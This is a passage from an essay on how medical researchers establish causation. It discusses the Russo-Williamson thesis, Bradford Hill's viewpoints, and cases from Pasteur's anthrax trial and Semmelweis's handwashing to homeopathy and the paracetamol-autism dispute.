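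Sorting by method also fails because one study can play different roles for different claims. Under Shan and Williamson's definitions, a study that measures A and B together to see whether they are associated is an association study for the claim that A causes B. A study that measures A together with an intermediate step D is a mechanistic study for that claim, but an association study for the claim that A causes D. In *Evidence, illness, and causation*, Fiorentino and Dammann (2015) use "exposure-outcome evidence" for what others call difference-making evidence. According to a summary in The Reasoner, they argue that both kinds of evidence consist largely of observed associations, so epidemiologists and laboratory scientists can each produce either kind.

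Louis Pasteur's anthrax trial of 1881 is a good test of these definitions. Pasteur and his colleagues divided 50 sheep at random into two groups, vaccinated one group, and then injected every sheep with anthrax bacilli. All 25 unvaccinated sheep died. The only vaccinated sheep to die was a pregnant ewe, from complications of the pregnancy. Clarke and colleagues present the trial as the evidence of correlation that finally persuaded people that the bacillus causes anthrax. But every sheep received the bacillus, so the trial compared vaccinated with unvaccinated sheep, not exposed with unexposed ones. It was an association study for the claim that the vaccine prevents anthrax. It supported the claim about the bacillus less directly, because it would be odd if a vaccine made from weakened bacilli protected sheep from a disease that the bacillus did not cause.

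### Five findings about one drug

A hypothetical drug for high blood pressure shows how evidence is sorted into statistical and mechanistic. Its makers designed it to block a receptor, a protein on the muscle of the artery wall that makes arteries tighten. The claim to assess is that the drug lowers patients' blood pressure.

| Finding | Evidence of a correlation? | Evidence of a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
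| Randomised trial: pressure falls by 12 mmHg on the drug and 4 on placebo | Yes | Yes, if the trial excludes other explanations of the difference |
| Dose-response curve: larger doses lower patients' pressure more, but the curve levels off | Yes | Yes, because a limited number of receptors would produce this shape |
| Receptor binding: in a dish, the drug attaches to the receptor | No | Yes, of the first step |
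| Knockout animals: the drug lowers pressure in ordinary mice but not in mice bred without the receptor | In mice, but only indirectly in patients | Yes, because the effect in mice depends on the receptor |
| Imaging: patients' arteries widen after a dose | Not unless the researchers also measure blood pressure | Yes, of an intermediate step |

The binding study is the clearest case of evidence that supports only one claim. The drug could bind perfectly to the receptor without changing patients' blood pressure, for instance if the liver destroys it before it reaches the arteries. The imaging study could easily support both claims. If the researchers scanned treated and untreated patients and took their blood pressure at the same visit, they would have measured the cause, the effect and a step in between.

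Clarke and colleagues count a dose-response curve as a strong indicator of both correlation and mechanism. A rising curve alone is weaker evidence of a mechanism than they suggest, because larger doses often have more noticeable side effects. Patients who notice these effects may guess that they are getting the real drug, and their expectations could also produce a rising curve.

The exact shape of the curve is more informative. In the simplest model, a drug at concentration C occupies a share C / (C + K) of its receptors, where K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. If the fall in blood pressure is proportional to this share and can be at most 10 mmHg, then concentrations of K, 4K and 9K lower pressure by 5, 8 and 9 mmHg. A chemist can measure K in a dish, without patients. If the curve in patients bends where the dish experiment predicts, the drug probably works through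 that receptor, since a drug that worked in some other way would match the prediction only by coincidence. Neither the dish measurement nor the patient curve would show this alone. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because real effects are not always proportional to the share of receptors occupied.

### From trials to a mechanism

The table's first row counts the trial as evidence of a mechanism, although the trial didn't examine any receptors. This relies on Williamson's scheme for inferring a mechanism by elimination, which applies when many good studies agree on a large effect, nothing else explains it and nothing counts against a mechanism. Williamson sets no minimum number of studies or effect size. Together, the studies need only establish a genuine correlation and rule out bias and confounding.

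In *Evidence evaluation and the epistemology of causality in medicine*, Auker-Howlett (2020) describes how a trial rules out explanations that random assignment alone cannot. The placebo group shows how much patients improve without the drug's active ingredient. In the invented trial, that improvement accounts for 4 of the 12 mmHg. Blinding keeps patients from learning that they are on placebo and treating themselves with something else.

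That leaves a difference of 8 mmHg. If several large trials produce this result, chance is a poor explanation. Both groups took part over the same months, so a time trend would have affected them equally. Swallowing a tablet is neither part of having low blood pressure nor another name for it. Later blood pressure cannot have influenced who got the drug, because the drug was assigned at random. The remaining explanation is that the drug lowers blood pressure by some mechanism, though the trials don't show which one. This inference is not a proof, since an explanation that nobody has considered could still be correct.

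A very large effect can make chance an unlikely explanation even when the sample is small. Of Pasteur's 50 sheep, 26 died, including the ewe. If the same 26 would have died whichever group they were in, the probability that a random division would put 25 of them in the unvaccinated group is about one in five trillion.

Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, doubts that population studies can establish that a mechanism exists, because they provide so little evidence of its details. But the thesis requires establishing only that a mechanism exists, and the argument by elimination does not depend on any details. A better reason for doubt is that investigators may seldom rule out every other explanation.

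Clarke and colleagues think a single trial is rarely large and good enough to establish a causal claim, and Williamson thinks even a group of studies seldom does so on its own. But Williamson's evidence comes from evaluations of suspected carcinogens. Randomly exposing people to a suspected carcinogen is unethical, so these evaluations mostly lack randomised trials, the strongest kind of clinical study. They are therefore a poor guide to how often clinical studies alone can establish causal claims about drugs, which companies routinely test in randomised trials.

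Clarke and colleagues also point out that researchers need knowledge of mechanisms to design a trial. The results of a blood pressure drug trial will depend on whether it recruits people with moderately or extremely high pressure, and on whether it includes people with diabetes. This is a good reason to doubt that trials ever work without any knowledge of mechanisms. But such knowledge is mostly about the disease, and researchers can have it without any evidence that the drug being tested has a mechanism.

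### Difference-making on a smaller scale

If trials can be evidence of mechanisms, evidence of mechanisms may, conversely, be just more difference-making evidence. One of Clarke and colleagues' own examples suggests this. In 1892 cholera struck Hamburg but largely spared the neighbouring city of Altona, even though the Elbe carried Hamburg's sewage downstream past it. Altona, unlike Hamburg, filtered its water slowly through sand. Robert Koch, who had isolated the cholera bacterium eight years earlier, proposed that the sand removed it, and tested this by counting bacteria in the water before and after filtration.

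Clarke and colleagues call the comparison of the two cities evidence of correlation and the bacterial counts evidence of a mechanism. But both compare what happens with and without a filter, even though Koch compared water and others had compared cities.

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation generalizes this point. On this account, X makes a difference to Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is ideal, roughly, if it changes X and can affect Y only through that change. A thermometer's reading rises and falls with a room's temperature, but forcing the reading up would not warm the room, so the reading is not a cause of the temperature.

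Marchionni and Reijula apply this idea to each link in a mechanism. The invented drug blocks a receptor, which widens the arteries and so lowers blood pressure. Each step is a causal relation, so an experimenter can test it by changing one component and watching the next. The breeders of the knockout mice did this when they removed the receptor. Marchionni and Reijula conclude that mechanistic evidence is difference-making evidence about the components of the pathway between cause and effect.

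They take an example from criminology, the "broken windows" theory that visible signs of petty crime encourage serious crime. To test a policy based on the theory, researchers could choose neighbourhoods at random for stricter policing of minor offences and then count serious crimes. To test the mechanism, they could randomise the visible signs themselves. Both would be randomised experiments, differing only in the cause they varied.

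Some philosophers reply that a set of such dependencies leaves out how a mechanism works. The political scientist David Waldner argues that explaining why pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster requires describing combustion and the relation between torque and force, and that adding more variables between the pedal and the speed would not do this. In medicine, statins lower cholesterol because their shape lets them occupy the place on an enzyme where the liver's raw material for cholesterol would otherwise attach. On this view, a description of a mechanism must include its spatial organisation and the continuous process that runs through it.

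Marchionni and Reijula answer that researchers often have no direct evidence of a continuous process and instead infer it from patterns of correlation. They also doubt that physical continuity means much for psychological and social mechanisms, such as people's habit of sticking with a default pension plan. Many details of a process also make no difference to its outcome. If a new default makes people save more, it probably does not matter which bank holds their money.

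Organisation affects the outcome, but interventionists can accommodate this. Someone who doubts that a chimney's height matters can remove the top half and see whether the smoke still rises. Some evidence about organisation may not come from making such changes. A picture of a drug lodged in its receptor, for example, involves no comparison. But the picture is good evidence of a mechanism only to someone who already knows what the receptor does, and researchers usually learn that by blocking or removing the receptor. Marchionni and Reijula are therefore largely right that the two kinds of evidence are not fundamentally different.

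The two claims are still distinct, because an investigator can have evidence for one and lack evidence for the other. As with Reiss's violent television, opposing effects could cancel out. If the kidneys responded to the invented drug by retaining enough salt, every experiment on the pathway from the receptor to the arteries would succeed, but patients' blood pressure would not change. Conversely, the trial could show a fall of 8 mmHg without showing whether the drug acts on the arteries.

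As supporters writing for EBM+ stress, the thesis is neutral on what causation is, so an interventionist could in principle accept it. But Shan and Williamson argue that if causation were only difference-making, establishing a correlation would be enough and investigators could ignore mechanisms. This does not follow on Woodward's interventionist account. A correlation in Williamson's sense holds after investigators have controlled for the confounders they had reason to suspect. If an unsuspected confounder produced the correlation, intervening on the supposed cause would not change the supposed effect, so an interventionist also needs more than a correlation. But she has no reason to insist that the extra evidence concern a mechanism, since a well-run randomised trial already intervenes on the cause.

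### Whether the thesis forbids anything

Williamson's scheme defends the thesis against the smoking example but leaves it open to the objection that it is trivial. If good trials are evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, someone who follows ordinary evidence-based medicine can meet the thesis's requirement by reading only trials.

Williamson denies this, arguing that his approach and present-day EBM lead to different verdicts. One of his examples is a tongue-in-cheek trial in which patients had shorter hospital stays if somebody prayed for them years after they had left. His approach leads to rejecting the causal claim, because established science has no place for such a mechanism, whereas he thinks EBM would require accepting it. He also holds that no randomised trial is needed to establish that parachutes save lives, because the mechanism is so well understood.

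The parachute example does not show that the thesis has content. The thesis states what investigators need to establish a causal claim, so it can only rule out inadequate evidence. To conclude that nobody needs a trial of parachutes, Williamson has to add a separate claim, which he also accepts, that a correlation and a suitable mechanism are together sufficient.

The thesis does prohibit accepting the result in the prayer example, but anyone who takes account of everything they know will reject it anyway. Shan and Williamson acknowledge the general principle that people should consider all the available evidence, and they argue that their theory is more informative because it specifies which evidence bears on a causal claim. This argument is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a mechanism is an extra requirement.

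The thesis would add an extra requirement only if investigators could establish a correlation and exclude every other explanation of it without establishing that a mechanism exists. On Williamson's scheme they cannot, because trials establish the mechanism by excluding the other explanations. So the thesis forbids investigators from inferring a cause while another explanation remains open. Defenders of trials forbid this too. Auker-Howlett, citing Howick, describes EBM itself as inferring causes by ruling out plausible alternatives.

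Supporters could strengthen the thesis by agreeing with Wilde that population studies cannot establish that a mechanism exists. But the thesis would then rule out a great deal, including the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. If supporters instead use the surveys to answer the smoking example, they cannot claim that the thesis requires much more than careful epidemiologists already provide. This weaker version is close to a truism about what a causal claim implies. Its practical value depends on how often trials leave other explanations open, since studies of receptors and knockout mice can then help decide between them.

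## Weighing an association: plausibility and coherence among Bradford Hill's viewpoints

The best-known guide to ruling out other explanations of an association comes from *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture on occupational illness by Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's collaborator on smoking. Hill assumed that investigators had already found a clear association that chance was unlikely to explain. For him, the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurs. Explaining how it does so might take a great deal of research, and he thought doctors could sometimes act before that research was done.

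He proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine an association. Hill did not sort them by kind of evidence, as the last column does.

| Viewpoint | Question to ask | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Difference-making |
| Consistency | Have different investigators found the association in different places, times and circumstances? | Difference-making |
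| Specificity | Does the excess appear only in particular workers and particular diseases? | Both, because the diseased organ can hint at the route |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the disease? | Both, because the delay has to suit the mechanism |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Both |
| Plausibility | Does existing biology give a reason to expect the effect? | Mechanism |
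| Coherence | Would a causal link conflict with known facts about the disease? | Both |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when people remove the exposure? | Difference-making |
| Analogy | Does a similar exposure cause a similar disease? | Both, indirectly |

Hill thought that none of his nine viewpoints could provide indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that "none can be required as a sine qua non". Aronson (2018), in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, makes an exception for temporality, because an effect cannot precede its cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, accept this but point out that the wrong time order rules out causation only in the cases where it occurs. If some workers were already coughing when they joined a cotton mill, the mill did not cause their coughs, but it may have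 caused other people's.

### What Hill meant by plausibility and coherence

Hill thought it helpful if a suspected cause was biologically plausible, but he called this "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day. When Percivall Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps had far more scrotal cancer than other men, no biological knowledge existed to support or refute him. A nineteenth-century essayist ridiculed the idea that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from the vermin on sick people's bodies, but body lice do spread typhus. Rothman and Greenland conclude from the typhus example that judgements of plausibility too often rest only on prior beliefs.

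Coherence is a weaker requirement than plausibility. Hill took the term from the committee that advised the US Surgeon General on smoking, and he meant that a causal interpretation "should not seriously conflict with the generally known facts" about a disease. A claim is plausible only if existing knowledge supports it, but it can be coherent even if existing knowledge has no bearing on it. Pott's claim was therefore coherent long before it was plausible. People often obscure this difference by using "implausible" both for claims that biology contradicts and for claims that biology does not yet support.

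Hill's own examples blur his distinction between plausibility and coherence. Under coherence he listed the changes in smokers' airways and the carcinogens in cigarette smoke, which give a positive reason to expect cancer and don't merely avoid conflict with known facts. Rothman and Greenland call the distinction "a fine one", and Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, find coherence "poorly delineated from plausibility".

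Hill also thought laboratory evidence could greatly strengthen a causal claim, but that the lack of it could not cancel out observations in people. For example, arsenic causes skin cancer in humans, although nobody at the time had produced the same effect in an animal. Snow's conclusion about cholera would have been almost beyond dispute if Koch had been there to find the bacterium in the well. Koch's work came thirty years later, and the delay made the conclusion harder to defend against critics but, in Hill's view, did not really weaken it.

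This is right when nobody has looked for the laboratory evidence. But if finding it would raise an investigator's confidence, then failing to find it after a thorough search should lower that confidence at least slightly. The failed experiments with arsenic were weak evidence only because animals are an imperfect guide to human cancer.

*Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of face mask research, presents Hill as more demanding about mechanisms. He had led a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in tuberculosis, but he did not think its positive result established that the drug was effective, because bacteria can become resistant. This is consistent with the 1965 lecture. Resistance gave Hill a specific biological reason to doubt the benefit, which is a problem of coherence, and he could take it seriously without demanding a plausible mechanism for every claim.

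### The nickel refiners of South Wales

Hill's best example of a convincing case without a known mechanism comes from a nickel refinery with about a thousand workers and pensioners. He compared their deaths in 1929–1938 with the number expected from national death rates, and Doll later did the same for 1948–1956.

| Cause of death | 1929–38: actual | 1929–38: expected | 1948–56: actual | 1948–56: expected |
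|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 16 | 1 | 48 | 10 |
| Cancer of the nose or sinuses | 11 | Less than 1 | 13 | 0.1 |
| Other cancers | 11 | About 10 | Not given | Not given |
| All other causes | 67 | 72 | Not given | Not given |

The association is extremely strong. If one lung cancer death was expected, sixteen or more would occur by chance about once in fifty trillion times. In the later period, nasal cancer killed 130 times as many men as expected. The association is also specific. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, so the men were not simply unhealthy. The excess deaths occurred entirely among men who worked in the chemical processes.

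The timing fits too. Nobody who joined the refinery after 1923 had developed nasal cancer, so the men who died of it in 1929–1938 had started work at least five years earlier, and those who died in 1948–1956 at least 24 years earlier. The refinery made certain changes in 1923, before anyone had recognised a hazard, which created something close to an experiment. Men who joined afterwards had no excess of lung cancer either. Later recruits had less time to develop cancer, which weakens the comparison, although the first of them had more than thirty years by 1956.

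The remaining viewpoints add less. There was no evidence of consistency, because Hill knew of no parallel investigation and Doll's follow-up concerned the same refinery. The comparison between chemical workers and other men gives at best a crude gradient, because Hill gave no measurements of exposure. Chimney soot, another workplace substance that causes cancer, provides an analogy. A causal link is coherent with the location of the tumours, since anything the men inhaled would reach the nose and lungs. But plausibility was weak, because nobody had identified the substance responsible and no animal experiment had offered any clue until shortly before Hill wrote.

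Hill nevertheless doubted anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard. His verdict would therefore be the same without considering plausibility. It would change only if he required a plausible mechanism, because the hazard would then remain unproven despite the deaths.

Plausibility matters more when an association is weak. Suppose, leaving confounding aside, that one death from lung cancer was expected and that the only possibilities are chance and a hazard that triples the death rate. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare, independent events, then n deaths are 3ⁿ × e⁻² times as probable with the hazard as without it. For three deaths, this ratio is about 3.7. An investigator who ignored plausibility and started at even odds would then put the probability of a hazard at 79%, while one who found the mechanism far-fetched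 and started at 1% would put it at only 4%. With sixteen deaths, both would be more than 99.99% sure.

Rothman and Greenland see some value in quantifying prior beliefs this way because it lets others see when someone starts from a dogmatic position, but they deny that it makes plausibility objective.

### How the viewpoints became a checklist

Hill rejected hard-and-fast rules of evidence, but other researchers soon called his viewpoints "criteria". Rothman and Greenland suggest that such lists are popular because they seem to offer "a road map through complicated territory". *An epidemiological examination of the subluxation construct using Hill's criteria of causation*, a 2009 paper on a chiropractic theory, describes the nine viewpoints as "fundamental prerequisites", the opposite of what Hill said. According to *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent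 mental health*, a 2025 review, researchers have since applied the viewpoints in psychiatry, behavioural science and health economics.

Some reviewers count how many criteria an association fulfills. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* awards one point for each and treats a total of one to three as low confidence in causation, four to six as moderate, and seven to nine as high. The nickel refinery case gets five points, for strength, specificity, temporality, experiment and analogy. An assessor might then note that inhaled substances reach the nose and lungs, and award a point for plausibility and another for coherence. The total rises to seven, and confidence from moderate to high, because she counted one fact twice. If she awarded only the point for coherence, the total would be six and confidence would stay moderate. The scale also gives the loose analogy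 with soot the same weight as a 130-fold excess of nasal cancer.

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill’s Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, argue against scoring and adding up the viewpoints because no algorithm can deliver a causal inference. Shortening the list reduces double counting but does not solve this problem. *Pediatric acute kidney injury and adverse health outcomes* shortens it by setting aside coherence, specificity and analogy as having limited use. Specificity deserves more weight than that. Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, defends it against epidemiologists who think it assumes that each disease has one cause. At the refinery, it was among the strongest reasons to suspect the chemical work.

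Another danger is that researchers decide what is plausible after they have seen the results. Biology has so many possible pathways that a researcher who explains why an exposure raises the risk of a disease could often have explained just as easily why it lowers the risk. If she could have found an equally good explanation whatever the data showed, her explanation is no evidence for her conclusion. It counts for more if she wrote it down in advance, or if it predicts something she has not yet observed.

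Even a successful prediction can support the wrong mechanism. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who thinks that swamp gas causes malaria and tests the idea by draining some swamps. Malaria becomes rarer there, as predicted, but the reason is that mosquitoes have lost their breeding grounds. The experiment is good evidence that draining swamps prevents malaria, but not that the gas causes it.

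*Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the appeal and the limits of Hill's list. It examines whether obesity causes a type of asthma that starts late and does not involve allergies, and reports that the evidence satisfied all nine viewpoints "to varying degrees". It also misquotes Hill as exempting temporality from his remark that no viewpoint is indispensable.

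Meeting all nine viewpoints is weak evidence if any degree of support counts as meeting one. For plausibility, Leija-Martinez and colleagues describe twelve layers of biology between fat tissue and the lining of the airways, in enough detail for readers to check them. This is better than just asserting plausibility, but a more detailed account can be wrong in more places. If all twelve layers had to be correct, and each independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole account would have a 28% chance of being correct.

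Their numerical evidence is more persuasive. In studies that followed people over time, the risk of asthma was 32% higher for each additional five points of body mass index. Mendelian randomisation instead uses gene variants that influence weight. Because people inherit these variants largely at random, confounding by diet or income is less likely. This method gave an increase of about 5% per point, which compounds to 28% over five points. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is hard to dismiss. But Leija-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that few genetic studies yet separate the types of asthma, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

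### Revising the list

In 2009 Howick, Paul Glasziou and Aronson dropped specificity and regrouped the remaining viewpoints into three kinds of evidence. Direct evidence covers the size of the effect compared with what confounding could explain, its timing and location, and whether it varies with the dose and reverses when the exposure stops. Mechanistic evidence covers whether a plausible mechanism exists. Parallel evidence covers coherence, replication and similar effects from similar causes.

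The regrouping makes the list easier to compare with the Russo-Williamson thesis, because plausibility is now the only mechanistic item. Separating it from coherence also makes it less tempting to count the same evidence twice, although Aronson still notes in the 2018 table that the two are related. However, investigators cannot tell from the groups how much each kind of evidence should count.

Shimonovich and colleagues restate the viewpoints with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their simplified example, alcohol weakens the immune system, which leads to active tuberculosis, while overcrowding leads to both drinking and tuberculosis. Drawing the arrow through the immune system replaces a vague appeal to plausibility with an explicit assumption that others can challenge, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. Shimonovich and colleagues found no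 clear role for coherence in such diagrams.

The diagram also shows why a gradient can mislead. If heavier drinkers live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis will rise with alcohol consumption even if alcohol does not cause it. Investigators could check for this by looking at head lice, which spread in crowded homes but are not caused by alcohol. If drinkers still have more lice after the analysis adjusts for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the result for tuberculosis is suspect. This test keeps what was useful in specificity without assuming that a cause has only one effect.

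Diagrams suit some problems that Hill's list does not. *Causality analysis of toxicological mechanisms in networked systems*, a 2026 review, argues that the viewpoints work best for one agent acting through one pathway, whereas biological systems contain feedback loops and back-up pathways. A chemical may do no visible harm until the back-up pathway also fails. Its association with the harm may then look weak and inconsistent and lack a clear gradient, even though the chemical is a cause.

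*Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* recommends testing rival explanations directly, for instance by calculating how much of an association a particular bias could produce. Rothman and Greenland describe an earlier test of this kind. Women who took oestrogen after menopause were diagnosed with cancer of the womb lining more often. Critics suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who then found cancers that were already there. Since the bleeding tends to start soon after treatment begins, this explanation predicted the greatest excess among women who had taken oestrogen only briefly. But the excess among recent users was the same however long they had taken it, so earlier detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. The causal explanation did not fit perfectly either, because it predicted a higher risk with longer use.

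## Rejecting or accepting an association because of its mechanism

Hill would not demand a plausible mechanism, but he let a serious conflict with known facts count against a causal claim. A trial that began as a joke is an extreme example of such a conflict. In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) studied 3,393 adults whose bloodstream infections a hospital had detected between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, long after every patient had gone home or died, he randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group.

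In the prayer group, 475 of 1,691 patients (28.1%) had died in hospital, compared with 514 of 1,702 (30.2%) in the control group. Chance could easily produce a gap this size. But the prayer group had left hospital sooner (P = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (P = 0.04). A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment does nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

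Randomisation only divided old records into two groups, so any difference between the groups had to be due to chance. With three independent outcomes, the probability that at least one would reach significance by chance is 14%. The second significant result adds little, because patients with long fevers tend to stay in hospital longer. *Prayer and healing*, a review of such trials, also notes that the medians of the two groups differed only slightly.

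Williamson thinks EBM would have to accept this trial's result, and the trial's later treatment gives him some support. A Cochrane review of ten prayer trials pooled the deaths in Leibovici's trial with those in the others and gave his trial 75% of the weight, which made the combined effect on deaths statistically significant. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) complain in *Divine intervention?* that the review never mentioned when the praying took place. Yet all three worked at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a central EBM institution, and they readily rejected the trial. Leibovici later called it a "non-study" because no result could have changed anyone's mind.

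### Precognition and homeopathy

Other researchers have reported equally strange results in earnest. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition, with more than 1,000 participants, and eight gave statistically significant results. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and they were right 53.1% of the time even though the computer chose the position only after the guess. In a study published in 2023, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated this experiment with over 2,000 people, who were right 49.9% of the time. Anyone who rejected Bem's conclusion in 2011 because the future cannot influence a guess was right to do so, even without knowing what had gone wrong in his experiments.

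Homeopaths dilute their remedies, often extremely. A remedy labelled 30C has been diluted a hundredfold thirty times, which leaves one part in 10⁶⁰. If the maker starts with 6 × 10²³ molecules, roughly the number in 18 grams of water, the chance that a final bottle of the same size contains even one of them is about 6 in 10³⁷. Edzard Ernst, a physician who has long criticised alternative medicine, argues that homeopathy cannot reasonably work, but that the many poor studies with positive results could easily give the impression that it does.

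Sceptics often answer that the trials have mixed results overall. Williamson points out that this reply is not always available, because only positive studies exist for some particular homeopathic treatments and precognition experiments.

### Low prior probability or evidence against a mechanism

In such cases, Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the trial. Suppose a trial has 80% power, meaning that it has an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works, and a 5% chance if the treatment does nothing. A positive result is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the treatment works, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 16. Even odds become 16 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 16 to 999, so the claim is still very unlikely to be true.

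Real trials also go wrong in ways the 5% figure leaves out, such as faulty blinding or fraud. Suppose that bias alone produces a positive result in one trial in ten, whatever the treatment does, and that the probabilities for the other nine are unchanged. The probability of a positive result is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.82 if the treatment works and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it does not. The factor, which is the ratio of these, falls from 16 to about 5.7.

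| Prior probability | After a positive trial (factor 16) | After a positive trial that allows for bias (factor 5.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Repeating the trial helps only if the repetitions do not share a bias. Three independent positive trials, each multiplying the odds by 16, would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 80%. But if there is a one in ten chance that a flaw in the standard method makes every trial positive, even an endless run of positive trials cannot multiply the odds by more than ten, and the probability never exceeds 1%. A single replication by a sceptic who uses a different method may therefore be stronger evidence than a dozen by enthusiasts who use the standard one.

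Williamson dislikes this Bayesian approach because people can choose their priors as they like. He adds that even "objective" versions usually need a high prior probability of deception or experimental error, which believers in the treatment will dispute. On his own account, well-confirmed science that leaves no room for a mechanism is itself evidence that undermines both the inference to a mechanism and the inference from the trial to a genuine correlation. The causal claim is then not established, even if the trials would otherwise have been enough.

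This replaces a bare number with a reason that other people can check, but somebody still has to judge whether a theory is well enough confirmed to overrule a good trial, and a homeopath can dispute that judgement as easily as a prior. Williamson's verdict is also coarse, since "not established" applies both to retroactive prayer and to a claim that is more likely true than not. The Bayesian calculation shows how far apart the probabilities of these two claims are and how much new evidence would matter.

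Stating a prior probability and listing what the mechanism requires work better together than either does alone. Jørgensen and colleagues call the prior probability that prayer heals "extremely small" and justify this by listing what would have to be true: a god exists, prayers somehow reach that god, and the god responds by changing what would otherwise have happened. A reader who disagrees with their prior can at least see which assumption to dispute.

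### Mobile phones: a claim left open

The cancer agency IARC faced a less extreme case when it evaluated mobile phones. The largest study, INTERPHONE, compared people with and without brain tumours in thirteen countries. The tenth of users with the most hours of calls had about 40% higher odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour, and a large Swedish study also found a correlation. According to Williamson, IARC judged the evidence of mechanisms to be weak and considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, but did not rule out causation. It classified the phones' radiation as "possibly carcinogenic".

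Physics gives a limited reason to doubt that phones cause cancer. Breaking a chemical bond in DNA takes several hundred thousand times the energy of a single photon from a phone, so phone radiation cannot cause cancer by breaking those bonds directly. This does not rule out other mechanisms, because many carcinogens act without breaking DNA directly.

According to Williamson, the missing mechanism kept the claim from being established. It probably mattered, but the study also had problems. Regular phone users as a whole had fewer gliomas than non-users, which suggests that the comparison group was unrepresentative, since few people think phones protect the brain. An assessor who ignored mechanisms could also have concluded that the claim was not established. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of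 brain cancer.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Doctors can also reject a true claim because it lacks a known mechanism. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital assigned women to one of its two maternity clinics largely by the day they arrived. Medical students, who also dissected corpses, trained in the first clinic, and midwives trained in the second. Many more mothers died in the first, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth.

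Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the first clinic, suspected that the students carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands. A colleague had died with organ damage similar to that of the mothers who died, after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. In May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among mothers in the first clinic fell from 57 of 312 (18.3%) in April to 6 of 268 (2.2%) in June.

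| | First clinic: deaths | Second clinic: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46, before handwashing | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848, the first full year of handwashing | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

Deaths fell in the second clinic too, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. But the gap between the clinics disappeared. If the first clinic's death rate had kept its old ratio to the second's, about 121 mothers would have died there in 1848 instead of 45.

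Most doctors were not convinced that handwashing helped, and philosophers disagree about what this shows. Russo and Williamson treat the case as a correlation that did not establish causation until germ theory supplied a mechanism. Broadbent thinks the evidence established the benefit of handwashing well before anyone found the mechanism, which would mean that the doctors who held out were wrong.

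Doctors resisted Semmelweis's findings for several reasons. He let colleagues announce them and did not publish his book until 1861. He also insisted that decaying organic matter was the only cause of childbed fever, when many doctors would have accepted it as one of several. Carl Braun, his successor in the clinic, listed thirty causes and put matter from corpses twenty-eighth. Semmelweis did have a mechanism, but his critics found it incredible. The Danish obstetrician Carl Levy objected that the traces left under a student's fingernails were far too small to kill, and compared them to homeopathic doses.

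Scientists now rightly make Levy's objection against homeopathy. It failed in Vienna because he assumed, without good evidence, that the harmful matter was a poison whose effect depends on the dose, when it was alive and could multiply. Doubts about Semmelweis's explanation were also a poor reason not to wash with chlorine, which might have saved lives in some other way even if he was wrong about the particles.

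### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

In the dispute over paracetamol and autism, a proposed mechanism lent support to a doubtful association. Paracetamol (known in the United States as acetaminophen and sold there as Tylenol) is the usual treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy. In September 2025 the White House's *FACT* (2025) cited "mounting evidence" of a connection between its use in pregnancy and autism. The same day the FDA, the US drug regulator, began the process of changing the drug's label. It cited several large cohort studies, including the Nurses' Health Study II, but acknowledged that nobody had established a causal relationship.

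The FDA (2025) also wrote to doctors that a very young child's liver may still be developing, which may limit its ability to process the drug and might magnify the concern. This mechanism made a contested association look more worrying.

Supporters of the link had statistical evidence for it. *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD* reports that in 2021 a group of scientists found associations with developmental disorders, including autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in 26 of 29 observational studies. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* pooled eight studies with over 2.5 million patients and found a modest but significant rise in autism diagnoses. AJMC (2025) reports that most of the studies in a review led by Diddier Prada at Mount Sinai also found positive associations, though Prada warned women not to stop taking medicines without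 consulting a doctor.

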